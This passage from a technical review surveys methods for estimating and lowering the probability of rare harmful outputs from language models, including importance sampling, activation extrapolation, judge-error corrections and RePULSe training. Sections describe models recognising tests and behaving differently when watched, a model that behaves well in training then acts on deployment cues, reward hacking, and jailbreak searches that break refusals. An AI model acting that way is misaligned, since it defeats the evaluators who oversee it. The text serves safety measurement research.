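This tests new wordings, not new requests. Each original request had 25 rewrites, and the chance that all 25 landed outside the test set was about 1 in 7,500. Every request in the second set was therefore almost certainly in the test set too, in another wording. Real users will also ask for things that no tester thought of.

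The formula also can't forecast risk above that of the worst test prompt. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) = 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. The straight line of Jones and colleagues is meant to extend the forecast past this limit. The two approaches complement each other, because the line could be fitted to importance-sampling estimates of actual harm instead of the probability of a fixed sentence.

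### Rare inputs under greedy decoding

The straight-line method relies on near misses, meaning prompts that produce harm occasionally but not often. With greedy decoding there are none to count, because each prompt either always leads to a given output or never does. Wu and Hilton studied this case under the name low probability estimation. The tester specifies a distribution D of inputs exactly, chooses a target token t, and tries to estimate

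P(M(x) = t), for x drawn from D

where M(x) is the model's most probable next token after input x.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One consisted of random fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and another of capital letters following "He screamed:". They drew each token independently, which makes the text unnatural but gives every input a known probability, as importance sampling requires.

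Wu and Hilton compared four methods meant to estimate the probability of rare tokens better than plain sampling does. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate. With that many runs, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is one in 10 million.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of answers, by drawing inputs that are more likely to produce the target token.

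Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities separately at each position. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the new probability is

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x) / T)

The score sᵢ(x) is a gradient-based estimate, averaged over sampled inputs, of how much placing x at that position would raise the target's logit. T controls how strongly the method favours tokens with high scores. With T = 1, if one token scores 2 points higher than another, the method multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4. Because the scores and the sampling depend on each other, the method updates them in turn over 256 batches.

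ITGIS can miss targets that depend on combinations of tokens. Suppose the model produces the target only when the last two input tokens are the same. No single token then makes the target more likely on average, so raising the probability of any one token helps little.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x) / T)

Here M_t(x) is the target's logit after input x. There is no simple way to sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under the distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. More generally, a method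 for finding bad inputs can also be used to estimate their probability if the tester can calculate how much more likely the method makes each input.

### Estimating without finding a trigger

Importance sampling returns zero if it never finds an input that produces the target output. Finding one can be impossible in practice even when the output's probability is easy to estimate by other means. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating all codes as equally likely gives a good estimate of the chosen code's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

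Their other two methods follow this idea, which they call activation extrapolation. Both run the model on random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would lead to the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler of the two. It measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, and fits a normal distribution to these shortfalls. If the average shortfall is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the shortfall drops to zero, five standard deviations below the average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with a few adjustable constants.

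Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the activations from which the model computes its logits and splits each into a component along one direction that is especially important for the target and a remainder. It then combines the component from every input with the remainder from every other input. About 65,000 real activations give 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. Sorting the components allows QLD to count the ones that would without checking every pair.

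The method helps most when both parts contribute equally. In an idealised case, estimating a token probability of one in 100 million would then take about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, recombination adds nothing. The estimate can also be biased, because the method treats the two parts as independent. It chooses them to be uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent, for example if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs.

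### Which methods worked

The next table shows typical errors as factors, calculated from the average squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low. The first row shows the error from using the same estimate for every token, which is about as accurate as plain sampling can be with this budget.

| Method | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
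|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. ITGIS was the best method on the one-layer model, and MHIS was the best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. Results also varied with the type of input, with ITGIS doing much better than MHIS on Spanish text.

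Even so, the best methods reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 14 to about 5. These results are also optimistic. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer facing a real rare event wouldn't know.

QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a higher error than importance sampling. This suggests that its main problem is the assumption of independence, which extra sampling can't fix. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because they might work where no search can find a bad input. For example, they worry about a model that behaves well in training and checks for signs that it has been deployed. A tester could define a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimate the probability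 of a catastrophic action under that distribution.

Wu and Hilton tested predictions of a single token after a few dozen random ones, which is very different from forecasting harmful answers in deployment. A developer worried about one token could block it, but most serious harm involves long answers or actions. The formal definition could cover some of these cases, for instance by having a second model decide whether a program contains a bug, but Wu and Hilton did not test this.

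### Moving through activations in stages

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu addressed the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies the splitting into stages described earlier to a model's activations instead of its answers.

The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target ranks first when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations from random inputs. At each stage, it sets a score threshold that about 40% of the activations meet, and copies those until there are 2,000 again. It then changes each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the threshold. At 40% per stage, estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes about 20 stages.

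GA-AMLS takes random steps through a model's activations. Activations vary continuously, so these steps can be small, which is impossible with text. To keep the steps from moving into regions that no input could reach, the method uses a Student-t distribution as a guide to which activations are realistic. This distribution resembles a bell curve but gives extreme values more probability. The method may still count activations that no actual text produces.

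Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with three of the earlier methods, without adjusting any estimates to the true values. They also corrected a fault in the original QLD software. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were generally too high. GA-AMLS estimates were centred closer to the truth but more widely scattered. Depending on the model and input type, GA-AMLS errors typically varied from token to token by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

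The better method therefore depends on how harmful overestimates are compared with underestimates. When the researchers penalised both about equally, GA-AMLS scored better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, QLD scored best on all three because its estimates tended to be high. GA-AMLS also took nearly seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with about two minutes for MHIS and just over one second for QLD.

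For some inputs, the estimates depended strongly on the assumed shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens with random hexadecimal inputs, varying how much probability the fitted distribution gave to extreme activations. With the heaviest tail they tried, none of the 12 estimates was more than 1,000 times too low. One was that low with their standard setting, six with a lighter tail, and 11 with an ordinary bell curve. Changing the tail made little difference for English text or Python code, so a setting that works on one kind of input may fail badly on another.

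### Calculating without samples

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment. Researchers there have since tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without running a network on any inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study by Wilson Wu, Jacob Hilton and others that does this for wide multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks than language models. The networks have random weights, and their inputs follow a bell curve.

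The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and variance and continues with measures of asymmetry and tail weight. For example, suppose a unit receives a value from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and replaces negative values with zero. Its output then has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Both can be calculated from the formula for the bell curve, without sampling any inputs. Repeating such calculations through the network gives an approximate distribution for its final output, including the chance that it exceeds a high threshold.

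For these random networks, the calculation can be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, even for some rare events. Random weights make the calculation much easier because the effects of many unrelated weights in a wide layer tend to average out. Training creates relationships between weights that this averaging doesn't capture, and the text a language model receives is distributed very differently from a bell curve.

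## How far can the estimates be trusted?

The methods above differ in what they estimate and how far anyone has checked them. In the table, "one prompt" means the harm probability H of a single prompt. "Random inputs" means the share of inputs that lead to a chosen token under greedy decoding. The times in the last three rows are for one token and a two-layer model.

| Method | Estimates | Access needed | Cost | Smallest probability checked | Usual error |
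|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | One prompt | Answers only | About 100/H answers for a 10% error | Depends on budget | None on average, but often zero with too few answers |
| Importance sampling, steered model | One prompt | Activations, token probabilities | 500 to 1,000 answers | About 10⁻⁴ | Mostly low |
| Iterative Unalignment | One prompt | Weights | Training, then 128 answers | 10⁻⁹ | Low if it misses a kind of harm |
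| Logit Path Extrapolation | One prompt | Logits of the model and a less safe copy | Up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling | 10⁻⁵, ranking only | Unknown |
| Markov chain | One prompt | Answers, and control over how they begin | Over 400 million tokens | About 10⁻⁵ | Low, sometimes zero |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | One prompt | Token probabilities, a trained twist | 1,024 to 14,336 answers | About 10⁻⁵ | Mostly low |
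| Weighted Ensemble | One prompt | Activations | 1,024 to 14,336 answers | About 10⁻⁵ | Mixed |
| Tree search | Lower bound for one prompt | Activations, token probabilities | 1,000 tokens | Not needed | Low by design |
| Extreme-value forecast | Worst of many prompts | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | 100 to 1,000 test prompts | Worst of 90,000 prompts | High |
| ITGIS and MHIS | Random inputs | Weights, exact input distribution | 1 to 2 minutes | 10⁻⁹ | Low, often zero |
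| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Random inputs | Activations | About 1 second | 10⁻⁹ | High |
| GA-AMLS | Random inputs | Activations | About 7 minutes | 10⁻⁹ | Small on average, but sometimes far too low |

The checks on probabilities of one in a billion used small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token. For harmful answers from a chat model, the lowest probability checked was about one in 100,000, and that check tested only how well the method ranked prompts.

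### Errors by the judge

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. A million answers then contain about 10 harmful ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate.

If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

measured rate = sH + f(1 − H), which gives H = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

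The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from a set of answers that people have also labelled. This works when harm is common, but rare harm requires an extremely precise estimate of f. In the example, people would have to label about 10 million harmless answers to reduce the typical error in f to 1 in 100,000, which is still as large as the true rate of harm. Even if f were known exactly, the number of false alarms in a million answers would typically vary by about 32, three times the number of harmful answers.

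*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator, s − f, is then close to zero. When harm is rare, the correction is unstable even with a good judge, because the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. The judge's error rates may also be wrong for the content that matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that error rates from a convenient validation set will be misleading if risky content is harder to judge.

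Having people check every flagged answer is more practical, since in the example they would read about 1,010 answers instead of a million. These checks remove false alarms but can't recover harmful answers that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge in a live system of transaction agents caught only about 20% of failure patterns. If a judge this weak reports no failures, the true rate remains largely unknown until people label some answers independently. Multiplying a measured rate by five would be only a rough correction, because the 20% refers to patterns of failure, not individual answers.

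False alarms can distort estimates even more in importance sampling. If an ideal proposal answers harmfully 20% of the time for a prompt with an H of 1 in 100,000, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.00005 and each harmless one has a weight of 1.25. In a sample of 500, one false alarm adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 250 times the true value. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about a third of samples would contain at least one. People checking flagged answers should therefore start with those that have the largest weights.

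Judge errors can also distort the reference values used to test a method. Pernice and Aranguri used GPT-5.4-mini to judge their 100,000 draws per prompt, and a single false alarm was enough to put a safe prompt in the harmful group.

### Limits of the ground truth

Researchers check their estimates against ground truth, a reference value that usually comes from a large amount of plain sampling. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 draws per prompt, which can at best show that H is below about 3 in 10,000. But they estimate H at 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is 60 million times lower than that limit. Plain sampling would need about 200 billion draws, on average, to produce one such answer.

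A very small importance-sampling estimate can come from a single harmful answer. In a sample of 500 answers from the proposal, one harmful answer with a weight of 2.5 in a billion gives an estimate of 5 in a trillion. The target almost never gives that answer, but it could give other harmful answers, missing from the sample, far more often. It is safer to read the estimate as "too rare for this sample to measure".

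Even reference probabilities based on very large samples are noisy for the rarest tokens. The 4.3 billion random inputs that Wu and Hilton ran would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so its reference probability would have a typical error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without the tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times. GA-AMLS then no longer consistently beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, especially on the two-layer model.

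Averaging can also make a method look more dependable than it is. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, twisted sequential Monte Carlo came close to the reference on average over 40 runs. But the standard deviation between runs was 4.31 in 100,000, over three times the average estimate, and 12.5% of runs returned zero. Importance sampling had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000 and returned zero in 10.9% of runs. With so much variation, a few very high estimates raise the average, and most runs probably gave estimates that were too low. Plain sampling with the same number of answers (14,336) would have a smaller standard deviation, about 2.9 in 100,000, but would return zero 84% of the time.

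### Harmful answers that the proposal misses

Importance sampling estimates are correct on average, but each one is much more likely to be far too low than far too high. Since an estimate can't be negative, frequent large overestimates would pull the average above H. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an estimate is at least k times H is at most 1/k. For example, the chance that it is at least 20 times H is at most 5%.

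Underestimates have no such limit. In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful answer, missing the wrong doses halved the estimate. If wrong doses had made up 99% of H instead of half, the estimate would have been about 100 times too low.

Such a miss may not be detectable from the sample. In a toy example by Yang and colleagues, the proposal concentrated on one side of the harmful region. Most samples contained nothing from the other side, so the measured mismatch was far smaller than the real one.

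The method depends on a search signal that guides the proposal towards harm. If the signal also favours some harmless answers, the tester only wastes draws. If it misses one way of causing the harm, training can make the proposal neglect answers that cause harm in that way, and the penalty that keeps the proposal close to the target can't restore them. A broad signal is therefore safer. For instance, to estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a tester could search for all delete commands, including those that would fail for lack of permission.

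A proposal can also become outdated when the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues reused their toxic-story samples with broader definitions, even the smallest change they tried left the estimates from both proposal methods 16% to 20% too low. A developer who tightens its content rules after a test should draw new samples. Building a second proposal in a different way is also a useful check. If the two estimates differ greatly and the judge is reliable, the higher one is usually the better guide, because large overestimates are rare.

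### Prompts that differ from real use

A precise estimate for a test prompt may be a poor guide to real traffic. Angell and colleagues chose prompts that were likely enough to produce harmful answers that they could check their results by plain sampling. They suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts to estimate how often harm occurs in normal use. For longer conversations, their method would also need a simulated user to write the later messages, and any flaws in the simulation would affect the estimate.

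If a risky kind of prompt makes up 1% of a test and 5% of real traffic, the test will understate its contribution fivefold, however accurately it measures H. Even realistic prompts may not produce an accurate estimate. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 started from real conversations, yet it predicted calculator hacking at less than a twentieth of the actual rate. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial release can partly correct for a mismatch between test and real prompts, but not for changes over time.

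### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can lower or raise a measured rate. The model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has detected a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

The probabilities of a model's answers depend only on the model, the sampling settings and the full prompt, which includes the system prompt and any tool results. If a test prompt exactly matches a real one, the probability of a harmful answer must therefore be the same under the same settings. A model's ability to recognise tests distorts an estimate only when the test prompts differ from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks that look suspicious in themselves. If users set the same tasks, the model will probably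 react to them in the same way in deployment, so the test is still fair. An artificial test environment is more of a problem because it doesn't occur in real use.

Models are getting better at spotting tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only these mentions would have wrongly suggested that the models were becoming less aware of tests.

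The evidence on how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour is mixed. The same paper cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also describes an outside evaluator declining to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

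Suppose a model recognises 45.5% of test prompts as tests and never answers those harmfully. If recognition is unrelated to risk, the measured rate is 54.5% of the real one, which is a small error by the standards of this field. But if the model recognises 99% of the risky prompts, the measured rate is 100 times too low. This is a serious concern because high-stakes prompts are often the ones that look most like tests. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise measurement of how the model behaves when tested.

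### Pricing underestimates and overestimates

An estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while one that is too high could cause a needless delay. Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss so that testers can set the relative price of these errors when they compare methods. For a true probability q and an estimate p,

loss = ∫ (t − q) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

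The integral adds up a penalty at every probability t between the truth and the estimate. Each penalty is the distance from the truth multiplied by a weight, (t + ε)^(−α), that is largest near zero. Underestimates cover smaller probabilities than overestimates do, so a higher α penalizes them more heavily. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. To average over many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α − 2), so a tenfold error counts about the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

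The next table gives the cost of a tenfold error after this scaling, with ε small enough to ignore.

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 283.5 | 1,750 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Their optional setting gives more weight to the rarest events, although those events have the noisiest reference values.

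The ratio of the loss for an underestimate to the loss for an equally large overestimate grows with the size of the error. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992 and one 1,000 times too high has a loss of 5.9, so one such underestimate adds more to the total loss than 160 such overestimates. The method with the lowest average loss therefore depends on α.

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
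|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth than QLD, but a few of its estimates are far too low, and at α = 2 those few account for most of its average loss. QLD has the lower average loss at α = 2, but it is still inaccurate. On the one-layer model, its loss for seven of the eight kinds of input was between 3.8 and 6.2, about the same as for estimates 120 to 1,300 times too high.

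Before choosing a method for a release decision, a developer has to decide how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. A method that overestimates the rate of harmful answers can block almost every model. If the limit is one in a million and the method's estimates are typically 500 times too high, a model whose true rate is one in 100 million will fail. A low estimate from such a method is still reassuring, but a high one is a reason to measure again more accurately.

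Importance sampling and some other methods tend to err low. A high estimate from one of these methods is strong evidence against release if people have confirmed the harmful answers, but a low estimate is only weak evidence of safety. The developer also needs a margin for error. If the limit is one in a million and errors can be as large as the factor of 16 that Yang and colleagues reported for their rarest events, the estimate would have to be below about 6 in 100 million, before allowing for mistakes by the judge or differences between test and real prompts.

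## Can training make rare harmful answers rarer?

If a model's estimated probability of giving harmful answers is too high, a developer can try to lower it with further training. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this slowly, because the model learns mainly from answers it samples, and rare harmful answers seldom appear among them. Other methods penalize harmful answers more strongly, search for harmful answers or the prompts that produce them, or remove the knowledge the model uses to produce them. Several of these methods lower the average rate of harmful answers, but researchers have rarely checked their effect on answers less common than about 1 in 10,000.

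### Pushing down a chosen answer

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences their model wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They kept the usual training loss and added a penalty for each unwanted token c:

unlikelihood loss = −ln(1 − p(c))

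In one version, the unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the text. In another, the model wrote a continuation and the loss penalised the tokens that formed repeated phrases. The second version greatly reduced repetition in under 1,500 updates.

A developer could use the unlikelihood loss against harmful tokens, but it works poorly on rare ones. Its gradient on the unwanted token's logit is p(c), the token's probability, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes rare, just as it does in ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues therefore minimise ln p(c), whose gradient is 1 − p(c) and stays close to 1 however rare the token becomes. In the idealised model with one good and one bad token, cutting the bad token's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million takes about 500,000 units of training time with the unlikelihood loss and about 3.5 with ln p(c).

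That speed depends on having the bad answer available at every step. If training has to wait for the model to sample the answer, it can lower the answer's probability only when the answer appears, so average progress is as slow as before. The direct loss also has no minimum, because ln p(c) can fall without limit, so a developer who weights it too heavily will damage the model's other answers. Welleck and colleagues studied repetition, which was a common fault, so their experiments don't show how either loss affects rare harmful answers.

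### Where the lost probability goes

Making one answer less likely makes others more likely, and some of those may be harmful too. But removing a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 frees only that much probability, so even if all of it went to other harmful answers, the total probability of harmful answers would not rise. The same update could do more harm by weakening the refusal, because all answers share the model's weights.

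Razin and colleagues call this fall in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement. It explains the earlier case in which preference training more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate. The mechanism is easiest to see with single tokens. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal state by a set of weights for that token. Suppose the state is a single number s, and the weights are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The logits are then s, −s and −2s. Training the model to favor "No" over "Never" increases the gap between their logits, which is −s − (−2s) = s, so it raises s. If s rises by 1, the logit of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2, but that of "Yes" rises by 1. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes the model more likely to answer "Yes".

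Real models have thousands of such numbers, but Razin and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained on one prompt with one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to a low of 0.39, averaged over ten runs, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained probability. Displacement can also be harmless. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as "yes".

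For longer answers, they add up the model's internal states over all positions in the preferred answer to get a vector a, and do the same for the rejected answer to get b. Their similarity score is

a·b − a·a

Two nearly identical answers score about zero, while answers whose vectors are at right angles score −a·a, which is strongly negative. Before training, a developer can use this score to find the pairs that cause displacement. These experiments measured refusal rates and the probabilities of common tokens. They show how training can accidentally make harm common, but not how often this happens with rare harm.

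### Training on the worst outcomes

A developer who doesn't know which answers to make less likely can train on whichever ones score worst. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that investors use for large losses, is the average score of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is 0.05 and there are 100 answers, CVaR is the average of the lowest five scores.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR to train GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, even when the opening was negative. Training first used every answer in each batch, so that the model could learn from good ones, then gradually dropped the best until only the worst fraction remained. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −0.44 after this training, compared with −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement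 learning and −2.61 with no further training.

Risk-averse training made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. In another test, increasing risk aversion by reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

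Each batch mixed different prompts, so the lowest scores probably came mostly from the hardest ones. Chaudhary and colleagues report average scores on these hard prompts. They therefore improved the model's typical answer to a hard prompt, but may not have made rare bad answers to any one prompt rarer.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead compare answers to the same prompt. They use the fact that, for scores R, CVaR equals the highest value that

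η − (1/α) × average of max(η − R, 0)

can take as η varies. A small network learns the best η for each prompt, and answers that score below it count heavily in training. The model also receives α as an input, so an operator can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a harmfulness test and on film reviews. Higher scores are better.

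| Training | Harmfulness test, worst 20% | Harmfulness test, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Earlier method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Earlier method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the harmfulness test, training with a low α greatly improved the worst answers without lowering the broader average. On film reviews, it may have lowered the broader average from 0.89 to 0.79, but scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The adjustable model did about as well as separate models for each level of risk. These scores come from the same automatic scorers used in training, although a separate judge model produced a broadly similar ranking.

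A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes up only 0.05% of the worst 20% of answers, so it barely affects their average. Setting α to 1 in 10,000 would focus training on that answer, but the model would have to write about 10,000 answers for each one used in training.

### Training a second model to find bad answers

RePULSe, the method of Zhao and colleagues, avoids this waste by having a second model look for low-scoring answers. Write p for the main model, q for the second model and r(y) for the reward of answer y. The answers to push down come from a target distribution

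σ(y) = p(y) exp(−b r(y)) / Z

where b sets how strongly the target favours low rewards and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of −5, while all other answers have a reward of 5. With b = 1, the harmful answer makes up about 69% of the target.

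The main model's loss is

loss = −(average of r(y) for y from p) + w × (average of ln p(y) for y from σ)

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second directly lowers the probability of the bad answers, and w sets its weight. Nobody can sample from σ exactly, so each update goes through four steps:

1. The second model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
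2. The software weights each answer by p(y) exp(−b r(y)) / q(y), so that together they approximate σ.
3. Training moves the second model closer to σ, using the mass-covering direction of the KL divergence so that it learns to produce many kinds of bad answer.
4. The main model writes its own answers, and training raises their average reward while lowering the probability of the weighted bad ones.

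Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad answers as well. This method compared the bad answers with each other and reinforced the least bad ones, so the main model quickly learned to give bad answers.

Only the smallest RePULSe experiment, the two-token test with DistilGPT2 described earlier, measured the probability of rare harmful outputs exactly. RePULSe kept lowering the probability of offensive words after ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled, with almost no loss of average reward. But that reward was a poor measure of quality here, because by the end of training the main model was continuing "This man is a" with phrases such as "member member", to which the toxicity classifier gave a high reward. With a strong KL penalty, the model wrote normal phrases such as "world leader", and RePULSe still produced fewer offensive words than ordinary reinforcement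 learning at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

Two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harm. SmolLM-135M-Instruct wrote up to 20 tokens per answer and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 100. The researchers counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. Most answers below these cut-offs were egregious. On new prompts, RePULSe produced fewer bad answers than the alternatives at the same average return, though for SmolLM this held only where bad answers were least common.

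The researchers also compared average returns for the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's answers and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. They chose these shares to match their cut-offs for bad answers, which suggests that bad answers occurred at roughly those rates. Each trained SmolLM produced 50,000 test answers, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about five would have been bad. Ten training runs would give about 50 bad answers, enough to compare methods but not to detect much rarer harm. The test also averaged over prompts, so it can't show how much the probability of harm fell for any one prompt. And because the same reward model guided training and defined bad answers, the results would not include any harm it failed to detect.

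RePULSe samples answers from two models, which roughly doubles the computation per update. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of sampled answers, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still outperformed the other methods when training was close to finished. With weaker KL penalties, where the models had more left to learn, RePULSe did far worse than methods that made twice as many updates. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better with ordinary training first, adding RePULSe near the end.

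It is unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. If a model already gives very few bad answers, the second model has little to learn from. The target distribution helps somewhat, because it favours lower rewards even among answers that are not bad enough to count as bad. When the researchers tried a target that included only answers below a cut-off, it worked less well, probably because the second model had nothing to learn from when no sample fell below the cut-off. Starting the second model from a copy that rarely refuses, like those used for importance sampling, might also help. The second model is trained to be harmful, so the developer has to keep it from being stolen.

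### Searching for bad prompts

While RePULSe looks for bad answers to prompts the developer already has, adversarial training looks for new prompts that make bad answers likely and adds them to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues made an early attempt to use adversarial training against very rare failures in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They wanted a story-writing model never to describe someone getting hurt, so they trained a classifier to reject such text and had people search for descriptions of injuries that it would miss.

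With a strict cut-off, even the initial classifier reduced the rate of injuries on ordinary story prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training had no measurable effect on that rate, which was already close to the lowest the study could measure. It did make the classifier harder to fool. The time people needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that suggested changes.

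RePULSe may also help against attacks. Zhao and colleagues took ten harmful prompts, used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to add ten tokens designed to break each model's refusals, and sampled 1,000 answers to each prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of the 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack success rate, but with only ten prompts, a single prompt changes a trained model's rate by 10 percentage points.

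Adversarial training often teaches a model to resist only the kind of search used in training. Wu and Hilton cite earlier work showing that this protection generally transfers poorly to other search methods. They also mention latent adversarial training, which changes the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. This method can expose a fault even when nobody can find a prompt that triggers it.

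### Training against an estimate

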